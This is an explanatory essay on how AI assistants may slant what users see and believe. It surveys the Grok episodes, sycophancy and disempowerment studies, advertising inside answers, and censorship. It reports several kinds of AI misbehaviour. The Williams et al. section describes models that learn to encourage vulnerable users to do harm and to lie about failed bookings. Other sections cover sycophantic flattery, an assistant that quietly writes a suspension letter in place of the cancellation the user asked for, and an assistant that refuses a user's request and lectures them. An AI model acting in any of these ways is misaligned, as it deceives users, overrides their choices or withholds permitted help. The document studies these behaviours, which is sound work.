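Fading limits the effect of a single conversation much more than that of daily use. Suppose an assistant's selection raises the shop owner's support for the cycle lane by 0.1 points a day, and that shifts fade at a steady rate that leaves 40% after 30 days, roughly as in the 2025 study. About 3% of the accumulated shift then fades each day, so the shift grows until that loss equals the daily gain, which happens at about 3.3 points. Daily use would sustain the shift, though most of it would fade within a month if the assistant stopped. An experiment lasting one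 day would probably find no effect.

The estimate of 3.3 may be too high, because it assumes that the hundredth slanted selection works as well as the first. Later selections probably have less effect, since the shop owner will have heard the arguments before. The estimate could also be too low, because a person who changes their mind may join a campaign or make new friends who reinforce the change. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effects or add to them.

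Competition between sources protects people only if the competing sources reach them. Suppose the shop owner would normally read one item a day for the lane and one against it, each moving their support by 0.1 points, so that the two cancel out. If the assistant drops half of the items against the lane, the average daily push becomes 0.05 points in favour, and support settles about 1.7 points higher at the same rate of fading. This happens without any item becoming more persuasive, because the assistant has removed some of the opposition that sceptics count on.

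Evidence from older media suggests that a steady slant can influence people even when they have alternatives. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the introduction of Fox News in 1996 led between 3% and 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. But a television channel shows everyone the same programme, and its slant is easier to notice than an omission from a private answer. The estimate makes it plausible that an assistant could have a lasting effect, but it doesn't show how large that effect would be.

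None of these experiments followed people for a year or more while their own assistants selected information for them in different ways. Such a trial could randomly assign volunteers to an assistant that follows their clicks, one that follows their written instructions, or one with a broad default. Secretly slanting people's news for a year would be hard to justify, but researchers could compare policies that each have serious defenders and describe them all to volunteers in advance. They would need to record what participants read and watched elsewhere to tell whether other sources had offset the assistant's influence. They would also need to test factual knowledge and opinions, and repeat the tests after everyone had returned to the same assistant for several months.

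The trial would need about 1,570 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two policies, which is large but feasible. An independent team could run part of it with a browser extension that reorders what people see, as Piccardi and colleagues did. Reordering would not be enough to test an assistant that writes a single answer. For that, the team would need either the developer's cooperation or its own assistant that people were willing to use for a year.

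## Cases in which owners, advertisers and governments have steered assistants

The researchers in those experiments knew which way their assistants leaned because they had written the instructions. Outside an experiment, someone who suspects a slant has to show that the answers lean one way, find what in the system causes it, and then ask whether anyone intended it. Intent is the hardest of these to prove, and it is still disputed in the best-known cases.

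### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, an assistant that also replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Musk had often promoted the same claim. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Aric Toler of the *New York Times* was the first to document the pattern.

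xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3.15 that morning without authorisation. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in the company's words, and broke its internal policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that the change had bypassed the company's usual review. The cause is therefore about as well documented as it could be, since the company confirmed it. Who made the change, and whether anyone senior wanted it, remains a matter of suspicion.

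In February 2025 xAI had already admitted that an instruction in Grok's prompt kept it from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. The company blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. xAI removed the instruction, but Grok's answers stayed milder. In tests that April it no longer repeated the criticism, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that the company was using other controls, such as further training. This is plausible but unproven, because routine model updates can also change Grok's answers.

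The day after the South Africa episode, Grok also questioned whether six million Jews died in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that the altered prompt had made Grok sceptical of "mainstream narratives". The evidence for that wording is Grok's own description of its prompt, and models sometimes invent such descriptions.

xAI promised to add checks, set up a monitoring team that works around the clock, and publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. IT-Online quotes the company as inviting the public to review every change. Publishing prompts would expose another edit like the one in May, but it did little to explain what happened next.

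In July xAI released Grok 4. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). In *Grok* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes repeating the test. He asked which side Grok supported and demanded a one-word answer. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict before answering "Israel".

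The system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk, and for controversial questions it called for sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. Grok's response to a small change in wording supported this guess. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. Another user asked the original question and saw Grok search for its own past statements rather than Musk's, and then answer "Palestine".

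xAI gave much the same explanation. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company called the behaviour wrong for a "truth-seeking AI" and on 15 July added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis. It also said it was working on a fix to the model itself. If this account is right, Musk influenced the answers without giving an order. On a definition of manipulation that requires intent, nobody manipulated the users, yet people who asked an assistant for its view received one modelled on its owner's.

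### Slanted edits and one guideline

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether models slant other people's words. They had nine models from five families draft posts from arguments and improve posts that people had already written, both of which social networks have offered as features. The texts covered 13 contested topics, and the researchers told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning.

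The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) with five classifiers, programs that compared it with human-written texts on each side. They then subtracted the original's score from the edited version's. Their main analysis counted only edits that left a post on the same side, because they reasoned that users would reject an edit that reversed their opinion. These results therefore cover only changes in how strongly a post supported its side, which a writer could overlook more easily than a reversal.

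Google's Gemma model shifted the posts it improved in a consistent direction on every topic in the main analysis, for example in favour of feminism and abortion and against atheism. Most other models behaved similarly. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, the models' edits also favoured gun control and legal marijuana and disfavoured the death penalty. A model's stated opinion correlated only moderately (0.41) with the direction of its edits. Models expressed a positive opinion of atheism when asked but still edited posts against it, so a test of stated opinions alone would miss this shift.

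To estimate how such edits could affect a whole network, the researchers adapted a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1 and keeps revising it. Each new opinion is λ times their starting opinion plus (1 − λ) times the average opinion their contacts seem to hold, so a higher λ means a more stubborn person. In the simplest version, the AI changes each expressed opinion x to mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the position it treats as neutral and m is the weight given to the original opinion.

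Suppose opinions average 0.40 at the start, ν is 0.80, m is 0.9 and λ is 0.3. One round of editing moves the average post by 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.04. Readers then drift towards the edited posts and write new ones from their changed opinions, which the AI also edits. If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, the final shift equals the first multiplied by (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]. Here that factor is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9, so the average opinion settles near 0.48.

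However gentle the editing, this multiplier can't exceed (1 − λ) / λ. This limit is 2.3 in the example and 9 if people give their starting opinion only a tenth of the weight. The multiplier therefore depends heavily on how stubborn people are, and the researchers tried a range of assumed values for this. They also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the shifts they had measured for Gemma. When 60% of users accepted Gemma's edits, average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the effect of a single round. It moved most when opinion was almost evenly split and the edits favoured the minority view.

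The researchers measured the slant in the edits but only predicted its effect on public opinion. They simulated users who accepted every edit once they adopted the AI, and did not observe any real person changing their mind. They also tested models rather than any social network's finished product. LinkedIn's tool for improving posts, which it offered for more than two years before dropping it in 2026, could have behaved differently from those models.

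The slant described so far may come from training data that the models largely share, rather than from anyone's choice. The last part of the study looked at a slant that a company's design choices produced. X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which Grok adds three points of context to a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated it from the prompt template that xAI publishes on GitHub and ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Another AI model then classified the resulting 1,170 claims.

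When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When the post was pro-life, most of the claims supported it and 4% opposed it. After accounting for repeated runs, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 38 points.

They then removed the template's four guidelines one at a time. Only the request for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" clearly affected the slant ("based" is internet slang for unapologetically going against fashionable opinion). Including it widened the gap by 20 points, and without it the gap was no longer statistically significant. This is unusually good evidence that the guideline caused the slant, though it covers only one subject and posts from 2016. It is little evidence of intention, because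 the guideline doesn't mention abortion and its author may never have considered it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European law probably permits slants like these. The EU's AI Act treats systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, but a tool for explaining posts has a different stated purpose. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to address risks to civic discourse, but it is unclear whether a court would count a one-sided explanation as such a risk if it contains nothing false.

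### Advertising beside the answer and inside it

Google began showing ads in AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of sponsored recommendations. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By early November, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were appearing in 89 countries, according to OpenAI figures in Medianews' Polish report *Reklama w ChatGPT daje sklepom w USA o 64 proc. mniej przychodu*.

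OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads will not influence answers and will be labelled and kept separate from them. The company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to. It says that advertisers can't see conversations and that ads are not allowed near subjects such as health or politics. Only adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan see ads, and free users can opt out of them by accepting fewer messages a day.

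*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares other companies' official positions on advertising as of May 2026. Microsoft puts paid ads in Copilot, separate from the answer. Meta says it may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads elsewhere on its platforms. Anthropic says that Claude will carry no ads and that advertisers will not influence its responses. According to the paper, no publicly documented system is known to auction ad space inside the text of an answer.

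Outsiders can check some of these promises without a company's help. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that Emma Lurie and three colleagues created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts for people of different incomes and ethnic groups and collected 3,602 ads. Accounts with lower incomes saw more ads, regardless of race. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for each extra $1,000 of household income, which compounds to roughly 64% for an extra $50,000. Advertisers' choices could have produced this pattern without anyone at OpenAI selecting poorer users.

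The promise that ads don't affect answers is much harder to test, because nobody outside the company can see what the answer would have been without them. In a working paper described in Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.*, Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze compared visits to 1,898 shopping sites before and after ads arrived in ChatGPT. They estimate that unpaid visits from its answers fell by 6% to 8% in countries with ads, relative to the EU, which had none at the time. But in four of the five groups of launch countries, visits were already following a different trend from the EU's before ads began. Even if ads caused the fall, some people could simply have clicked an ad instead of a link, without any change in the answers.

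The same paper explains why the promise may become harder to keep. A visit from a ChatGPT ad earned American shops $0.89 on average, compared with $2.45 for one from a Google search ad. Kommersant's *ChatGPT не дружит с рекламной выручкой*, a Russian newspaper report, quotes the researchers as saying that OpenAI could earn more by integrating ads more closely into its answers, at the risk of losing users' trust.

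Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what such a change might achieve. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. They designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The detection score below is the share of books each participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no steering scored zero.

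| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

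Choosing at random would have produced a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so position alone did little, and the large effect came from the model's recommendation. OpenAI's separation of ads from answers would therefore prevent most of this influence if the company maintains it. Labels were a poor substitute, since the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could have been due to chance.

It is less clear that the readers lost anything. They could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others did. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books they had promoted, the share of readers in the persuasion groups who kept them fell by only about five percentage points. But the promoted books were random, so they were probably no worse than the alternatives, whereas real advertisers may pay most to promote products that would not win on merit. *Just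 Ask for a Table* revisits an earlier experiment in which the operator gave 23 models a mild instruction and most then recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much.

That study also found that users can defend themselves by asking for a table. A request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) cut sponsored recommendations to a forty-seventh of their previous rate on average in ten open models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. A traveller who sees every price side by side no longer depends on the model's recommendation, but few people will think to ask for a table unless they already suspect a problem.

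Ads can also enter an answer without the assistant's maker selling them. Many assistants use a standard called the Model Context Protocol to call on outside tools, for example to look up hotels. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines tools that place ads in the results the model reads before it writes its answer. The assistant's maker could keep every promise about its own ads and still pass on a slant that a tool's owner sold. Clear labels may help more here, because earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that a "Sponsored" label makes an AI agent less likely to choose an item.

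### Governments

A government can impose a slant by law. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values", and assistants from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek commonly refuse to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The rules are public, and anyone can reproduce a refusal. A refusal may still go further than the law requires, because a company that fears punishment has reason to be cautious.

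Users can see when an assistant refuses to answer, but they may not notice when its summary of Chinese history leaves out the protests. If a model is open-weight, researchers can narrow down the cause of a slant by running the model on their own computers and asking it the same questions they ask the company's app. A slant that appears in both probably comes from training, while one that appears only in the app comes from a filter or instruction the company added.

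The US government has pressed developers through its purchasing and the FTC's draft policy on accuracy. These measures show what officials want from assistants, but not that any particular answer changed.

### Which cases users could notice

| Case | How it came to light | How long it lasted | Could an ordinary user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on South Africa | Off-topic public replies | A few hours | Yes |
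| Grok's milder answers about Musk and Trump | Repeated tests | From February to at least April 2025 | Only by comparing old and new answers |
| Grok searching for Musk's views | Users read its search record | About six days | Only by opening the record |
| "Explain this post" on abortion | Researchers removed guidelines one by one | Unknown | Hardly, from a few posts |
| Slanted edits of posts | Researchers scored many thousands of edits | Unknown | The writer might, readers could not |
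| Ads beside ChatGPT's answers | OpenAI announced them | Since February 2026 | Yes, but not an effect on answers |
| Refusals by Chinese assistants | Direct questions | Continuing | Yes, but not an omission |

The South Africa episode ended quickly because Grok clumsily inserted the subject even into replies about baseball. An owner who wanted to change minds would not do this, and a slant that affected only relevant questions might have lasted for months. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often steering happens, since they overrepresent the kinds that people can see. In July, Howard and Willison could catch Grok searching for Musk's views because xAI displayed its searches. If the company had hidden them, users would have seen only a one-word answer.

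## Whether reliance weakens the user's judgement

An assistant can slant its answers even if no owner, advertiser or government wants it to, because users like answers that agree with them. Users rate those answers more highly, and the developer trains the next model partly on the ratings. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, can therefore grow from one model to the next. Memory can have a similar effect without further training, since a model with a record of the user's opinions can fit its answers to them.

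The loop also makes ratings less useful as a check, because a thumbs-up may mean that an answer was good or only that it was pleasant. Users can also mistake an assistant's agreement for evidence that they are right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop owner sees a 50% chance that the cycle lane will be good for trade and asks the assistant. An honest assistant answers yes 90% of the time if the lane is good for trade and 30% of the time if it isn't. Its yes triples the odds, so the owner's estimate should rise to 75%. A sycophantic assistant answers yes in both cases, so its answer shouldn't change the estimate. But an owner who thinks the assistant is honest will still raise the estimate to 75%, and to 96% after three yes answers that seem independent. *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, quotes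 Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University warning of "a feedback loop where users become increasingly confident in their misconceptions".

### What ratings can teach a model

An early test of the loop used simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model from Meta on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a second model. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. When all the users rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in, it learned to do so. After the researchers reduced that share to 2%, the model learned to identify those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, giving the others sensible advice.

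Targeting some users can raise a model's total approval. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve of sensible advice and two approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sensible advice gets 98 approvals, one that encourages everyone gets two, and one that gives each group what it approves of gets all 100. The developer would see satisfaction rise, and a tester who posed as an ordinary user would find nothing wrong.

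The remedies Williams and colleagues tried worked only in part. Adding safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a booking task where the assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, this filtering stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead. The experiment used small models and artificial users, so it shows what ratings can teach a model but doesn't establish what any company's assistant has learned.

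### Agreement and memory

Sycophancy in real products is common and usually less dramatic. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. One possible reason, suggested by a 2025 preprint of the study, is that the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often than other answers did. The flattery may therefore have worked partly by omission, which gave participants no false statement to catch. Participants rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and said they were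 more likely to use it again.

Most tests of sycophancy use a model that has no information about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT and Penn State, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave several models these conversations, or a short profile drawn from them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from an online forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person was in the wrong.

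Without any history, the models gave sycophantic answers between 30% and 73% of the time. A memory profile raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1, so memory doesn't always make a model more agreeable. For some models, long conversations that had nothing to do with the user also raised the rate, which suggests the length of the input contributed as well as the personal details.

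The second half of the study tests for what Jain and colleagues call "perspective sycophancy", in which a model mirrors the user's outlook in its explanations without openly agreeing. This half is closer to the selection of information, because the two models had to choose one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or healthcare, and explain it. Participants rated how close each answer was to their own views on a four-point scale. Access to a user's history made no significant difference by itself, but participants rated answers a quarter to half a point closer when the model could describe their politics very accurately than when it couldn't infer them at all.

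The effect is modest, and the researchers had to build their own memory profiles because they couldn't study those in commercial products. According to CJR, no study has directly tested how personalisation changes the presentation of news. Lazar and colleagues wanted assistants to work from a profile that the user could inspect and correct. ChatGPT's users had a profile of sorts, but the same CJR article describes an analysis of 2,050 memories from 80 users, in which the system had created 96% of the entries without the user asking.

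### A study of 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of what reliance does to users, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. The paper gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could lead them to believe the forest is only scrubland, press them to put economic needs above the nature they care about, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

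A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, validating a questionable belief or giving biased information as moderate, and confirming a delusion as severe. A summary of the study by Anthropic, Claude's developer, gives these approximate rates:

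| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In some severe cases, Claude had "CONFIRMED" people's belief in a conspiracy against them. For an assistant that selects a person's information, the moderate cases may matter more, because they include biased information. About one conversation in 200 had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. At least moderate potential for any type of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about society and culture, but in under 1% of those about software.

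Claude seldom invented the false belief. Usually the user offered an interpretation, Claude endorsed it, and the user built on the endorsement. Users also asked for verdicts and scripts ("am I wrong?", "what should I say?") and rarely objected to what they got. Because they sought this influence, it is hard to call them victims of manipulation, but seeking it didn't make the resulting beliefs more accurate.

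In a separate sample of rated conversations, users gave more approval than average to those with moderate or severe potential for harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user's regret at sending a message that Claude had written. Approval was below average when users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Regret therefore corrects the ratings in some cases, but not when users don't know they have been misled.

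Developers don't usually train directly on raw ratings. They train a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and use its scores to train the assistant. The researchers tested one such model on 360 invented conversations, having it choose among up to 32 possible answers. Its choices did not much change the share of disempowering answers. The preference model was less biased than users' ratings, but its scores would do little to train the assistant to avoid such answers.

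Disempowerment potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. This trend comes from more than 500,000 rated conversations, and the people who rate conversations may have changed over the year. Newer models may have contributed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. The rate also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase.

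Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the study covers only its product. The researchers saw single conversations, not what people did afterwards, so they probably undercounted actual harm. More than 95% of the automated grades fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case could be graded as severe. The rates are therefore best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

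### Six ways to support a user's agency

The study of Claude's conversations can't show whether other assistants would have done better. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) compared 25 models from five developers on six behaviours that the researchers think support human agency, a person's capacity to shape their future by their own actions. For each behaviour, one language model wrote 500 queries and another marked the answers by deducting points from ten.

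| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value above a common one such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
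| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

A low score isn't always a fault, since an experienced user may prefer a quick answer based on a guess to a clarifying question. Low scores on the learning test are harder to excuse, because the user explicitly asked not to be told the answer and the typical model told them anyway. In the misinformation test, most models neither repeated the false claim nor pointed out that it was false. An assistant that did the same when summarising an article would leave the reader's mistake uncorrected but wouldn't add a new one.

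No developer did well at everything. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst at leaving the user's values alone, at 25.1%. xAI's models scored best at correcting misinformation but worst at deferring decisions to the user. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on social boundaries, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 12.7%, so developers can evidently produce this behaviour and later lose it. All these models have since had successors.

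Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a ranking. The queries were artificial and each consisted of a single message, whereas reliance develops over months. When 468 people marked some of the same answers, they often disagreed, and the automated marks matched their average better than individual people's marks did. This supports using the automated marks as a summary of opinion, but it also shows how little people agree about what respects a user's agency.

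### Doctors, newspapers and assistants

Critics of dependence argue that people who let an assistant select their information may lose the means to notice when it selects badly. But everyone depends on others for most of what they know. Patients can't verify their diagnoses, for example, and newspaper readers can't question the ministers they read about. Trusting someone better informed is often more reasonable than working things out alone, and a person who insisted on checking everything would end up knowing less. Sharma, McCain and colleagues likewise don't count deference as disempowering in itself. They count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to perceive the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values, which excludes obsolete skills such as navigating by the stars.

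Judging information is a skill, and a critic can object to losing it, but the critic must also explain why relying on an assistant is worse than relying on a doctor or a newspaper. One difference is that an assistant advises on more things. A doctor advises on health, and the patient can look elsewhere for opinions of the doctor. An assistant may recommend the doctor, summarise the newspaper and judge whether the newspaper is reliable. If it is wrong about something, it may also be wrong about the sources that would have exposed the mistake.

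Relying on a single source makes this worse. Suppose three independent sources each have a 20% chance of leaving out the survey of how customers reach the shop owner's street. Someone who reads all three has a 0.8% chance of missing it. An assistant that leaves it out 5% of the time is better than any one of those sources, but someone who uses only the assistant will miss the survey about six times as often as someone who reads all three. This supports the critic only if people would otherwise consult several sources. The assistant is an improvement for someone who would have read one article about the cycle lane, or none.

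Intimacy also matters. Doctors learn people's secrets too, but medical schools train them in ethics, and respect for the patient's interests and choices is central to their profession. An assistant can adapt to one person as a doctor does, but it lacks a doctor's established duties, and outsiders can't read its answers as they can a newspaper.

The claim that people lose the ability to judge information through lack of practice is, for now, the weakest part of the critic's argument. It is plausible, because someone who always reads summaries gets less practice at comparing sources. But Sharma, McCain and colleagues measured outcomes rather than capacities, the sycophancy experiments covered single conversations, and *HumanAgencyBench* tested models instead of people. People may also have little of this ability to begin with, since participants in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell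 when their partner's claims were wrong. An assistant might even improve people's judgement. Sturgeon and colleagues cite research in which conversations with a language model substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories. To test whether reliance weakens judgement, researchers could randomly assign people to use an assistant heavily or rarely for several months and then have them all assess unfamiliar articles without help.

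### Assistants that push back

Developers could try to protect users' judgement by prompting them to reflect, showing them disagreement, or adding friction, such as a pause before an answer. Simple warnings seem to do little. The Decoder reports that in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling participants that an answer came from an AI reduced the effect. Requiring some effort may work better. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) cites earlier research in which designs that made people examine an AI's advice reduced their overreliance on it.

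Jain and colleagues suggest that the system compare its answer with the one it would give without the user's history, though they did not test this. If the two differ, it could offer the other perspective. The shop owner might learn, for example, that the assistant would have put parking first for a stranger. Nobody has to decide which answer is right, so the comparison avoids some of the disputes about neutrality. But it can't detect a slant that both answers share. Even without any history, GPT-4.1 Mini failed to suggest any fault on the user's part in 73% of cases, and the comparison would miss much of that.

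The main objection to all these remedies is that users will leave an assistant that resists them. Participants in the sycophancy experiments preferred the flattering model, and Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could disempower them. Cheng and colleagues, quoted in CJR, therefore see a "perverse incentive" for developers to keep their models sycophantic. A company that adopts these remedies alone may lose customers to a more agreeable rival.

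The evidence for this is indirect, because people who say after one conversation that they would return may not stay for a year. Developers have also sometimes reduced sycophancy despite the incentive. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across its generations of models. Asking users for ratings later would help when they come to regret what they did. It would help much less with false beliefs, since users kept approving of those conversations even after acting on the beliefs. For beliefs, developers need a check that doesn't depend on user satisfaction, such as testing the accuracy of answers to people with different profiles.

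An assistant can also be wrong to resist a user. Yang collected public complaints about assistants that used a person's history against their current request. When one user asked for a last image prompt, the assistant refused, listed the earlier "final" attempts and accused the user of procrastinating. A friend might do the same, but the user had not asked for supervision. Resistance is easier to defend when the user has chosen it in advance, for example by asking the assistant to present the opposing case before agreeing with them on any political question.

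Whether the assistant resists openly also matters. In an experiment with 360 people, Yang compared an assistant that openly resisted an instruction with one that quietly wrote a suspension letter instead of a cancellation letter. Open resistance made people less likely to finish the task, but the letters they sent matched their instructions. The quiet substitution hardly affected how many people sent a letter, and 75% sent the assistant's version, including 11 who said at the end that they wanted to cancel. A developer that measured success by completed tasks would prefer the quiet version, although only the open one let users see that the assistant disagreed.

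## Whether users can verify and keep control of their assistant

A user who can see that an assistant disagrees with them can overrule it or stop using it. Many proposals for loyal assistants assume that users have this kind of control, but "under the user's control" can mean at least five things: that the user can set the assistant's aim, that they can see which aim it actually follows, that they can correct it, that they can leave with their data, and that no other party can override their choices. An assistant may meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, the shop owner might be able to tell an assistant to put council news first but have no way to check whether it does. The conditions also depend on one another, because a user who can't see that an assistant leaves out parking stories has no reason to correct it or switch to another.

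How well users can verify and keep control of their assistant depends largely on who runs the model. A hosted chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on the developer's servers. A third-party assistant, such as a small company's news reader, may send its requests to a closed model, whose parameters only the developer holds. An open-weight model can run on the user's own computer.

| Condition | Hosted chatbot | Third-party assistant on a closed model | Open-weight model on the user's device |
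|---|---|---|---|
| Set the aim | Within the developer's rules | Within two companies' rules | Yes, but on top of values learned in training |
| See the aim | Own instructions and some stored memories | Also the assistant's prompts, if its maker publishes them | All instructions and parameters, but not what the parameters mean |
| Correct it | By asking or by editing memories | Also by switching models, if the maker allows it | By retraining or replacing the model, given the skill |
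| Leave with their data | Partly | Depends on the maker | Yes, if they keep their own records |
| No override by others | No | No | Companies can't change it remotely, but hostile web pages may take it over |

A third-party assistant could still be more loyal than a hosted one, because its maker may have no advertising or shopping business to protect. Kapoor and colleagues accept that small companies could build agent advocates, which act only for their users, on closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic. They consider this arrangement too fragile, since the model's developer could change its strategy at any time.

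A settings page is also weak evidence that users control their assistant. In November 2026 two users sued Perplexity over Comet, its web browser with a built-in AI assistant, alleging that it kept collecting the addresses of the pages they visited after they had switched the collection off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. No court or independent technical investigation has confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026). Engineers can test such a claim by recording what the browser sends, but a slanted ranking is harder to detect because the answer looks ordinary to the user.

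### What a local model can and can't guarantee

An open-weight model on the user's own device comes closest to meeting all five conditions. No company can suddenly rewrite its system prompt, and the user's questions can stay on the device. Zhang and colleagues add that a person's device already brings together their activity from different apps. An assistant there could take account of a meeting or a tight budget without sending the details to a company.

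However, a model's values are in its parameters, so a user who downloads the model gets its values too. Google's Gemma, which made people's posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism, is an open-weight model. The shop owner could run it at home with the internet off and should expect similar edits. Open-weight models from China have to comply with the government's censorship rules. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2025 that people could still get round this censorship, but warned that this might not always be possible.

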